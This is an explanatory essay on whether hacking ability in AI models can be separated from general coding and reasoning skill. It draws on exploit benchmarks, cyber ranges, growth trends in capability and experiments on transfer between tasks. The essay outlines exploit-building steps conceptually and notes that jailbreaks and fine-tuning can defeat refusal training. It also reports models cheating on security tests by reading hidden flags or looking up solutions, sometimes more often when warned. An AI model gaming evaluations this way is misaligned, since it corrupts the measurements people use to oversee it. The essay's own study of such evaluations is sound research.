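# Can hacking skill be separated from general problem-solving skill when AI models are trained?

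## What hacking skill consists of, and what it would mean to separate it

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to find flaws in software or networks and use them to gain unauthorized access or control. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now have a good deal of this skill. They gained it during the same years that they improved at programming, debugging, reasoning, and long tasks unrelated to security. AI developers want to offer the general skill to everyone, but most would rather not give hacking skill to criminals. One solution would be to train a model that has the general skill but lacks the offensive kind. Whether this is possible depends partly on how models learn and partly on whether attacks require anything that ordinary programming doesn't.

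### How a model gets its skills

AI models are trained in stages, and a model can pick up hacking skill at any of them. The first stage, pretraining, is by far the largest. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, papers and program code, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In doing so it learns languages, facts, what programs look like, and whatever the web holds about security, from textbook chapters to accounts of old break-ins.

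Mid-training continues the prediction task used in pretraining, on a smaller, selected mix of data. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and the final stages in which more specialised data (code, mathematics, instructions) is mixed into general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers use it to improve mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents without losing basic abilities.

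In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the ones that score well. A task, its tools and its scoring rule together make up an environment. A typical programming environment might contain a broken program, a command line, and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. In it, the model practises running code, reading error messages and trying again. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples to teach it a particular behaviour or job. Developers often fine-tune a model before RL, and anyone who has a copy of its weights, the numbers that make it up, can fine-tune it further later.

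Leading companies seldom publish how they train their models, so the best sense of the scale of each stage comes from an open model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training (under 2% as much), then another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the texts the model can handle. The team then fine-tuned the model on worked examples, tuned it on pairs of better and worse answers, and trained it with RL. For the larger model, everything up to the long-text stage took about 47 days and everything after it about nine. The content of the stages also overlaps. The Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later stages, so a developer who wants to keep a subject out of one stage has to check the stages around it too.

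Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much a later training stage depends on what a model learned in an earlier one. They used very small models and synthetic arithmetic word problems, so they could control every example. They varied how often a second story setting appeared in pretraining, always in very easy problems, and then gave each model the same RL, half of it in that setting. When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in that setting. At 1%, RL worked, even on the hardest problems. I wouldn't expect these percentages to carry over to hacking and to models thousands of times larger.

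The pattern might carry over, though, with RL building on abilities the model already has from pretraining, even when those abilities are weak. If so, a little security text left in the pretraining data could affect hacking skill far more than its share of the data would suggest.

### From a flaw to control of a machine

Suppose a program receives messages that each begin with a number giving the message's length. The program copies that many characters into a storage area with room for 256, but the programmer forgot to check whether the message would fit. This usually causes no problem because most messages are short. But if a message has 300 characters, the extra ones overwrite whatever the program keeps next to the storage area in memory.

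A flaw that an attacker could use, like this one, is called a vulnerability. To repair it, someone has to notice the missing check, trace where the length comes from, and add a line that rejects messages that are too long. Then they confirm that ordinary messages still arrive, and perhaps look for the same mistake elsewhere.

Someone who wants to exploit the bug starts as a careful maintainer might, by reading the code, spotting the omission and sending an overlong message to see the program crash. The maintainer then needs to know only enough to add the length check. The attacker has to learn what sits next to the storage area, which of the spilled characters land there, and what the program later does with them. The aim is to turn the accident into something repeatable, such as writing a chosen value at a chosen place in memory. Security researchers call a reusable building block of this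 kind a primitive. With good enough primitives, the attacker can make the program run instructions of the attacker's choosing, and a working program or input that does this is an exploit. Modern systems make this harder, for instance by shuffling memory addresses at every start or by limiting the memory that untrusted code can touch (a sandbox).

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured how far models get along this path, using 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They gave each model the source code and the official patch, so most of the finding was already done, and allowed 300 turns per attempt. Automatic checks then scored 16 separate capabilities. Below are the numbers of bugs, out of 41, on which three of the models reached each step, next to the ordinary programming work that the step most resembles. (The pairing is a loose one, and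 not Lee and Brumley's.)

| Step | Nearest ordinary work | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Code review | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Reach the faulty code | Writing a test for a given line | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the bug | Reproducing a bug report | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Build a primitive inside the sandbox | Debugging corrupted memory | 12 | 13 | 35 |
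| Build a primitive outside the sandbox | Low-level systems programming | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Run code of one's choice | Arranging machine instructions by hand | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Chain flaws through a network | System administration | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The early steps of hacking closely resemble ordinary programming work, and the later steps resemble it less. Debugging corrupted memory teaches a programmer a lot about how memory fits together, but the goal is to stop the corruption rather than exploit it, and hardly any ordinary job involves defeating a sandbox. Lee and Brumley hold that each step "demands different reasoning and different technical skill". Of the eight publicly available models they tested, four mostly stalled between triggering a bug and building a first primitive, and the other four mostly stalled at the edge of the sandbox. They often stalled with turns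 left, so more turns might not have helped. GPT-5.5 ran code of its choice on one bug, but only when run through OpenAI's own command-line tool.

Other testers make the same distinction. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows only that an attacker could reach a bug. *CyberBinGym* (2026) describes a case where two AI agents worked on the same flaw. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, corrupted the program's memory but concluded that the damage could not affect anything useful. OpenAI's Codex kept following the damaged data through the program, gained useful control of memory, and retrieved the hidden string that proved it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also has a gap between finding flaws and exploiting them.

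This suggests that hacking skill might be separable at the step between finding a bug and exploiting it. But exploitation may take the same skill as hard debugging, only more of it, and the weaker models may not have had enough. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, fits that explanation fairly well, since it completed the exploit on 18 of the 21 bugs where it got past the sandbox. We can't tell from these counts which explanation is right, because Mythos Preview may differ from the other models in size, data and RL all at once.

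Attackers usually want more than control of one program. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard seven-stage model of an attack: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and the actions that achieve the attacker's goal. Most of these stages involve mapping a network, reading configurations, moving between machines and keeping track of a long job, and have little to do with memory bugs. System administrators do roughly the same work with permission.

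Testers use two kinds of exercise for such skills. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a practice puzzle that the model solves by breaking into a prepared system and reading a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network, often without defenders, where the model attempts a whole multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. Such attacks may be the hardest part of hacking to separate from general skill, because an agent that can run a company's network already has much of what it needs to move through someone else's.

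### Limiting use and limiting ability

Developers now address hacking mostly by limiting how models are used. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, block requests or answers that look like part of an attack. Access rules restrict who can use the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes these measures from "capability limitations", meaning changes to a model's weights or training that leave it without the ability to hack. Its report on cyber risk describes such changes as still largely experimental.

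Anthropic's products show the difference unusually clearly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced two products built on the same model. Fable was released to the public with classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Mythos went to a small group of defenders with the cyber safeguards lifted. When Anthropic ran offensive tests on Fable and blocked the flagged requests outright, Fable made no progress. In more than 95% of sessions, the classifiers never triggered, and Fable performed about as well as Mythos in those sessions. The November 2026 versions also share one model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

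Measuring separation requires testing the model with its safeguards off. Testing only the public product would show nearly perfect separation, with offensive skill at zero and general skill intact, but the model still has all of its offensive skill, and switching off a filter makes it usable again without any training.

Unlike a classifier, refusal training changes the model's weights. But the Frontier Model Forum report describes it as changing surface behaviour while leaving the underlying capabilities alone, and lists two ways to defeat it, targeted fine-tuning and prompts that trick the model (jailbreaks). This matters most when the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, because classifiers and customer lists stay on the developer's servers.

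Limits on use can still be a reasonable choice. Anthropic reported that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and found none, although British government testers made some progress towards one in a short first attempt. Limits can also be adjusted for different users, so defenders can have Mythos while the public has Fable. A model that lacked hacking skill would be less useful to defenders too.

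### Three tests of separation

A developer might target the hacking ability itself by filtering the training data, leaving security tasks out of RL, or erasing knowledge from a finished model (unlearning). To count as separation, the result should be selective and durable, and it should last as general skill grows.

A selective method lowers offensive cyber skill and leaves general skill where it was. Raw scores mislead here, because some tests reward guessing: a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on a quiz with four options per question. So it makes sense to count each loss as a share of what the model scored above chance, and then to divide one loss by the other:

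$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before} - \text{chance score}} \qquad\qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{loss in offensive cyber skill}}{\text{loss in general skill}}$$

In a made-up example, a model's score on a four-option security quiz drops from 65% to 35%, so it loses 30 of the 40 points it had above chance, or 75%. Its score on a set of programming tasks, where guessing earns nothing, drops from 80% to 76%, a loss of 5%. Selectivity is 75 divided by 5, or 15. A value of 1 would mean the method made the model worse at both in equal proportion.

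Two points of noise in the programming score can double the ratio: if the score had dropped to 78% instead, selectivity would be 30. It is therefore worth reporting both losses alongside the ratio. The ratio also depends on which tests are used. Any method aimed at hacking would barely lower scores on history questions, but it might well lower scores on reproducing crashes and debugging memory errors, so a fair test of general skill should include those tasks. The choice of hacking test matters too, because a model could fail a security quiz and still write exploits. When a method acts during training, there is no earlier score to compare against, so the comparison has to be with a twin model that had the same training without the intervention.

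A method is durable if restoring the skill, for instance by fine-tuning, takes a lot of data or computing. A natural yardstick is the amount needed to teach the same skill to a model that never had it. If restoring the skill takes much less, the method mostly hid it. The 1% result of Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to worry, since it suggests that RL may be able to build on a faint trace of a skill. Testers also need thorough elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out the model's best performance. Otherwise an ability that a clumsy prompt failed to bring out will look like one that is gone.

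It is hardest to establish whether a separation lasts as general skill grows, because a stronger model might work out for itself what its developers kept from it. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a nearly deterministic exploit for a V8 bug, while the known public exploits for that bug worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, of *ExploitBench*, had discussed the same plan with another expert, but they had dismissed it as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information on the technique. This shows that a model can go beyond what people have written down, which is a problem for any method that only removes documents. It doesn't show that general skill is enough by itself, because Mythos Preview had presumably seen plenty of other material on exploits. A proper test would apply the same method to increasingly strong models and check whether the offensive score stays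 down. That is expensive, and a good result at one level of general skill would not guarantee the same at the next.

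## Did hacking skill in leading models arise from general training?

The clearest evidence would come from comparing two leading models trained identically, except that one practised on security tasks. No company seems to have published such a comparison, so outsiders have to infer the answer from finished models' test scores and what developers say about them.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

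When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its red-team researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit security flaws. They called the skill a "downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, training a model to program better also makes it better at hacking, and leaving security tasks out of training would do little to prevent this.

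The rival explanation is that the developer trained Mythos Preview directly on attacks, using RL. Sudden jumps in one ability tend to follow RL aimed at that ability, while a bigger pretraining run usually brings broader and smaller gains. Attack tasks are also well suited to RL. A program can check whether an attack worked, there is plenty of software to attack, and a company that already tests its models for hacking could turn those tests into RL environments with little extra work. Coding agents were by then good enough to succeed occasionally, so RL had some successes to reward. On this view, the developer could have left out the attack training, and the model would then have been much worse at hacking.

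Anthropic's researchers know what they trained on, so their statement deserves more weight than this outsider's inference. But the word "explicitly" does not rule out some security training, because a broad mix of programming tasks might include security puzzles, or bugs to repair that happen to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists public web text, public and private datasets and text written by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". Its description of the training does not mention security tasks.

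The two explanations predict different things:

| Question | If hacking is a by-product | If the model practised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Do other abilities jump at the same time? | Yes, about as much | Less than hacking does |
| Do models with equal general skill hack equally well? | Roughly | Only if their security training is similar |
| Can a weaker model reach the same level? | Not until its general skill catches up | Yes, with the right environments |
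| How well would a twin without security tasks hack? | About as well | Much worse |

Abilities other than hacking did jump with Mythos Preview. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one index of general ability covering about 300 models. The index rates models' ability and tests' difficulty on the same scale, and a model's chance of passing a test depends on the gap between the two. Around Mythos Preview, scores began rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the start of the speedup. The range is wide partly because few of the tests were hard enough for this model. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers, but it doesn't disclose what those advances were. Mythos Preview is also larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, as thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos #3*.

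Hacking scores jumped as well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a similar index, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These results don't show whether hacking jumped further than other skills, because Epoch AI measured months ahead of trend, Anthropic measured a change of slope, and they used different sets of tests.

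Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, far more at writing exploits than at reproducing known flaws. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a short description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Opus 4.6 had managed to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned this task into a test with 250 trials, using Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox. The company reports that Mythos Preview very reliably picked out the most exploitable bugs and built working exploits. Nearly all the model's successes used the same two bugs. With those removed, it could still run its own code using four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

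It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview became at finding flaws. Epoch AI notes that published vulnerabilities rose sharply after companies got access to the model, but so did spending on finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on its code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms.

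The clearest jump was in exploitation, which is further from ordinary programming than finding bugs is. That looks like the result of targeted practice, but it could also come from a moderate general improvement, because an exploit is a chain of steps that all have to work. If an exploit has five steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds in $0.6^5$, or about 8%, of its attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in about 59%. A 50% increase in the reliability of each step therefore raises the overall success rate more than sevenfold.

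An odd result from Anthropic is consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better on the Firefox test after Anthropic removed the two best bugs. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspect that Sonnet had identified those bugs as promising but used up its attempts on them without being able to turn them into primitives.

Different versions of Mythos Preview provide somewhat better evidence. Epoch AI explains that testers worked with two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The early one was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, and the one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the difference on The Last Ones, a test range that simulates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20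 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

Both checkpoints presumably have the same size and pretraining. If so, the difference comes from something in the later training, which improved hacking considerably. The cause might have been practice on attacks, or just more practice on programming and long tasks.

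The remaining prediction is that if attack environments were the main cause of the jump, other developers should be able to reproduce it without matching Anthropic's general progress. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But Mythos Preview did not yet exist four months before those releases, so this result shows open models catching up with its predecessors. They could also be catching up in general skill.

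It seems very likely that Mythos Preview needed its general skill to hack as well as it does. It is unclear whether it also needed practice on attacks. Its gains were concentrated in exploitation, which is weak evidence for practice, but Anthropic's own account is evidence against it. A list of the tasks used in RL would help settle the question.

### Hacking and software skill have grown at similar speeds

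AISI raised the by-product idea again after testing GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute wrote that if offensive skill is emerging as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. AISI tested what the model could do, but its forecast depends on where the skill came from, which the tests did not establish.

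GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, soon after Mythos Preview. We would expect two companies to reach this point within weeks of each other if general progress was improving their models' hacking skill, but also if both had begun training on attacks at about the same time.

Longer trends in hacking skill can be compared with those in ordinary programming, usually by measuring a time horizon. Testers record or estimate how long human experts need for each of many tasks, then work out the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability, often 50%. The research organisation METR developed the method for software tasks, and Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied it to offensive security with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports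 that the horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. By the end of that period, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts about three hours, if allowed two million tokens.

AISI did the same with its own security tasks and a stricter standard, 80% success. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. The institute set this beside METR's figures for software engineering, which imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The growth per year follows from the doubling time $d$ in months, as $2^{12/d}$:

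| Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive security (Lyptus) | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Offensive security (Lyptus) | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Offensive security (AISI) | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software engineering (METR) | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Hacking skill has therefore grown at about the same rate as software skill, or slightly more slowly. The two security estimates differ from each other by more than AISI's differs from METR's, so it is uncertain which skill grew faster. AISI's estimate was eight months as recently as November 2025. Only six of AISI's tasks last eight hours or more, and it timed human experts on just over a third of the set and estimated the times for the rest.

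This is mild evidence for a common cause, at least up to early 2026. But later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond AISI's trend for hacking, whereas adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. Mythos Preview seems to have gained more at hacking than at software, but the AISI tests had become too easy to show how much more. It solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task.

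### Why rising together doesn't show a common cause

If newer AI models score higher on both hacking and general problem-solving, that doesn't show that general training produces hacking skill. A newer model is usually larger than an older one and trained with more data and more RL of every kind, so its scores rise on nearly everything. Similarly, students at well-funded schools tend to do better in both physics and French, but that doesn't mean physics lessons teach French. If a school dropped its French lessons, its students' French scores would soon fall behind their physics scores.

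Researchers study such patterns with factor analysis. In the simplest version, each test score is the sum of a part that all the tests share and a part peculiar to that test:

$$\text{score on test } i = \lambda_i f + u_i$$

Here $f$ is the common factor (a single number for each model), $\lambda_i$ is how strongly test $i$ depends on it, and $u_i$ is everything else. If scores are standardised, the factor accounts for a fraction $\lambda_i^2$ of the variation on test $i$.

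A single common factor explains most of the variation in models' scores on general benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The 90% comes from principal components, a related method that tends to give too high a figure. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains that a principal component includes the noise peculiar to each test as well as the ability that the tests share.

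None of the five tests behind the 90% figure involves hacking, and no published factor analysis seems to combine hacking, coding and research tasks. We therefore don't yet know how much of the variation in hacking skill one common factor would explain. I'd guess a large share, because the trends match so closely, but even if it were 90%, we still wouldn't know what the factor is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an older analysis of 34 tasks in which the leading factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so part of what looks like general intelligence in these studies may simply reflect model size.

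One could try to remove the effect of scale. If $r_{hc}$ is the correlation between hacking and coding scores, and $r_{hs}$ and $r_{cs}$ are their correlations with scale, the correlation that remains among models of equal scale is

$$r_{hc \cdot s} = \frac{r_{hc} - r_{hs}\, r_{cs}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{hs}^2)(1 - r_{cs}^2)}}$$

In a made-up example, hacking and coding have a correlation of 0.85, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with scale. Correcting for scale lowers the correlation between hacking and coding to 0.04 divided by 0.19, or 0.21. That drop wouldn't show that the skills are separate, because scale might improve hacking by improving a general skill that hacking relies on. The correction would then remove the effect we were looking for.

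Correlations across released models also reflect the training choices that companies happened to make, and no statistical correction can remove this problem. If every company adds security tasks whenever it adds programming tasks, the two scores will move together however separable the skills are. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers a case where companies chose differently. Across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, one factor explains only 47% of the variation, and three together explain 77%. One of the three is how strictly a model refuses requests, which developers set at different levels. Hacking may be harder to separate from general problem-solving skill, because refusal is more a habit than a skill.

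### Cheating makes hacking look more general than it is

All these comparisons are valid only if hacking scores measure hacking. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this for the security company Dreadnode by running 22 models from seven developers on 23 CTFs from Cybench, a public set. The models had a command line, Python and web search. An AI judge read every transcript, a program looked for cheating the judge had missed, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

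With a neutral prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the hidden string from the test's files, and all but one of the models cheated. Excluding those passes lowered the average to 26.1%, and some models' raw scores were up to five times their scores without cheating.

The neutral prompt hadn't forbidden web searches, so "cheating" may be a harsh word for some of this behavior. Kouremetis therefore tried two warnings, and the sterner one listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The share of attempts with any cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating despite the sterner warning, and four cheated more when warned.

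Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating, in 0.3% of logs in one audit and 3.4% of successful attempts in another. Part of the difference may come from what the agents could access, since web search makes published solutions easy to find. Cheating also occurs on tasks other than old puzzles. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

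These shortcuts inflate scores and also bias the comparison between hacking and general skill. Searching the web well and noticing a stray file are general skills, so a model that is good at them can pass a hacking test without hacking. Its hacking score will then track its general ability whether or not its hacking skill does. The shortcuts would also make a training method meant to remove hacking skill look less effective than it is, because a model that had lost the skill might still pass CTFs by looking up the answers. Anyone testing for separation needs to block such shortcuts or read the transcripts.

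### The Zero Energy range

Earlier ranges such as The Last Ones contained a route that their builders had planted for an attacker to find. AISI's newest test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

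OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

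AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the task was also easier than a real break-in, because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

Other tests suggest a large improvement, but one less abrupt than the jump from no successes to only successes, which makes the ability look new. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations on attacks that a model has to carry out from start to finish, and the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On hard challenges involving real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top tier. A range that counts only complete break-ins can make steady progress look like a leap, for the same reason that a five-step exploit can.

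The models' methods are more informative than their success rate. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Good engineers do the same when they track down a fault in an unfamiliar system. This is probably the best evidence from any finished model for the by-product explanation, at least for attacks on networks. But RL on simulated networks would reward the same behaviour, and a range test can't show which tasks a model was trained on. Researchers have to control the training themselves to know that, and outside the large companies they can only do so with much smaller models.

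## What training on one kind of task does to the others

The simplest controlled experiment is to test a model on hacking, train it on something else, and test it on hacking again. A change in one ability caused by training another is called transfer.

### Estimating transfer from gradients

Let $\theta$ stand for all of a model's weights, $C(\theta)$ for its performance on coding tasks and $H(\theta)$ for its performance on hacking tasks. The gradient $\nabla C$ lists how fast coding performance rises as each weight increases, so it points in the direction of fastest improvement. A training step on coding moves the weights a short way in that direction, from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta \nabla C$, where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The effect on hacking is approximately

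$$H(\theta + \eta \nabla C) - H(\theta) \approx \eta \, \nabla H \cdot \nabla C$$

The dot is an inner product: multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. Take a toy model with only two weights, a coding gradient of (2, 1) and a step size of 0.01. One step raises coding performance by 0.01 × (2×2 + 1×1), or 0.05 points. The effect on hacking depends on the hacking gradient:

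| Hacking gradient | Inner product with (2, 1) | Change in hacking | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 + 2 = 4 | +0.04 | Coding practice also teaches hacking |
| (−1, 2) | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 | The skills are separate, for now |
| (−2, 1) | −4 + 1 = −3 | −0.03 | Coding practice damages hacking |

A real model has billions of weights, and two random directions in a space that large are almost exactly at right angles. A clearly positive inner product therefore suggests that the two kinds of task share something, such as reading code or running commands. The inner product is also the same in either order, so to a first approximation, if a small step on coding helps hacking, an equally small step on hacking helps coding.

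The estimate becomes inaccurate over long training because both gradients change as the weights move. Early steps might teach the model to use a command line, which helps with attacks, while later steps might fit it to the answer format of one coding test. Suppose hacking performance changes by $0.04t - 0.001t^2$ points after $t$ steps. Extending the initial rate of 0.04 points per step to 60 steps predicts a gain of 2.4 points, but the formula gives a loss of 1.2.

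The estimate can also miss transfer that comes later. If a model almost never succeeds at an attack, small changes to its weights barely alter its success rate, so the hacking gradient and the predicted transfer are both close to zero. After many more steps of training on coding, the model may become reliable enough to succeed sometimes, and its hacking score begins to rise. For these reasons, experimenters mostly compare scores before and after a whole training run.

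### Coding models that failed at CTFs

Early experiments seemed to show that training on coding doesn't transfer to hacking at all. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of SWE-agent-LM, an open model already fine-tuned on software engineering, on 323 CTFs from three public sets, written for high-school students, university students and professionals. For comparison, they also tested Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general model from the same family. They then fine-tuned all the models on 9,464 synthetic records of CTFs being solved and tested them again.

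| Model | High school (91) | University (192) | Professional (40) | All | All, after CTF fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 34.1% | 2.0% | 0% | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | 68.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM 32B | 34.1% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 12.7% | 26.3% |

Zhuo and colleagues concluded that the skills needed for debugging and completing code do not transfer to cybersecurity. When they read the smaller model's attempts, they found that it failed to follow basic instructions, which they blamed on severe overfitting to software engineering tasks.

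That diagnosis undercuts their broader conclusion. A model that can't follow a test's instructions will fail it whatever it knows about security. The larger SWE-agent-LM solved 34 fewer CTFs than the general model, and high-school puzzles accounted for 31 of that difference. On the university set, the two differed by one task. After the same CTF fine-tuning, the coding models nearly caught up, which suggests that they had mostly lost the ability to work in an unfamiliar format, although the fine-tuning also taught security and so can't prove this. Some of the difference may also predate the software engineering training, because SWE-agent-LM was built from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, not from Qwen2.5-Instruct.

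The failure wasn't specific to hacking either. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary programming in both SWE-agent-LM models and several similar ones, all tuned for SWE-bench, a test in which models fix reported bugs in real Python projects. Nearly half the tasks in the most widely used version of SWE-bench come from one project, Django. The researchers asked the models to write, complete and repair functions in Django itself, and found that the tuning helped little even there. SWE-agent-LM was good at one kind of programming test and unreliable on much else, including CTFs, so its results don't show hacking skill separating from general problem-solving skill.

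*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests two models that other developers made from the same open Qwen model. The paper also describes an effort to build hacking models, partly by getting around AI companies' safeguards. The parent model solved 19.68% of a university-level CTF set, while Nex-N2-mini solved 4.79% and Ornith 1.5 solved 23.40%. Li and colleagues conclude that coding-oriented training does not reliably transfer to CTFs. This fits the gradient picture, in which training on other tasks can help or hurt CTF performance depending on the tasks. But Nex-N2-mini's low score could again come from a broken format, and the paper doesn't report ordinary coding scores for the two models, which would help rule this out.

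Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, was competitive with larger models on software engineering tests and hacked about as well as three other open models. This makes it a weak example of a strong coder that hacks poorly. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the four models, allowing ten attempts per task. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. It wrote working exploits for 1 of 12 compiled programs, and the others did so for 1 or 2. None of the four took over any of ten practice machines, even though the testers supplied the answer to each step a model failed. On a multiple-choice security quiz, it scored 63.6%, and the others ranged from 61.4% to 70.5%.

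Code World Model scored low on these hacking tests, as did the models it tied or nearly tied with. It did rather well for its size, since Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, also solved 10 of the CTFs. A test that every model fails can't reveal a difference between them, and Meta did not report scores for Code World Model before its coding training. Meta also did not fine-tune it on attacks to bring out its best performance, although OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models. The report was meant to establish whether releasing the model would add to existing risks, and it doesn't show how coding training affected hacking skill.

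### Newer training transfers more widely

The early negative results came from small models, and at least the SWE-agent-LM pair had learned from a narrow set of examples. More recent training seems to produce broader improvements. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), RL on coding raised scores on all six coding and command-line tests. Scores rose by 7.6 to 20 percentage points on the four tests that came out after the researchers had collected their training data. The model also improved by more than 14 points on two tests that used an unfamiliar harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

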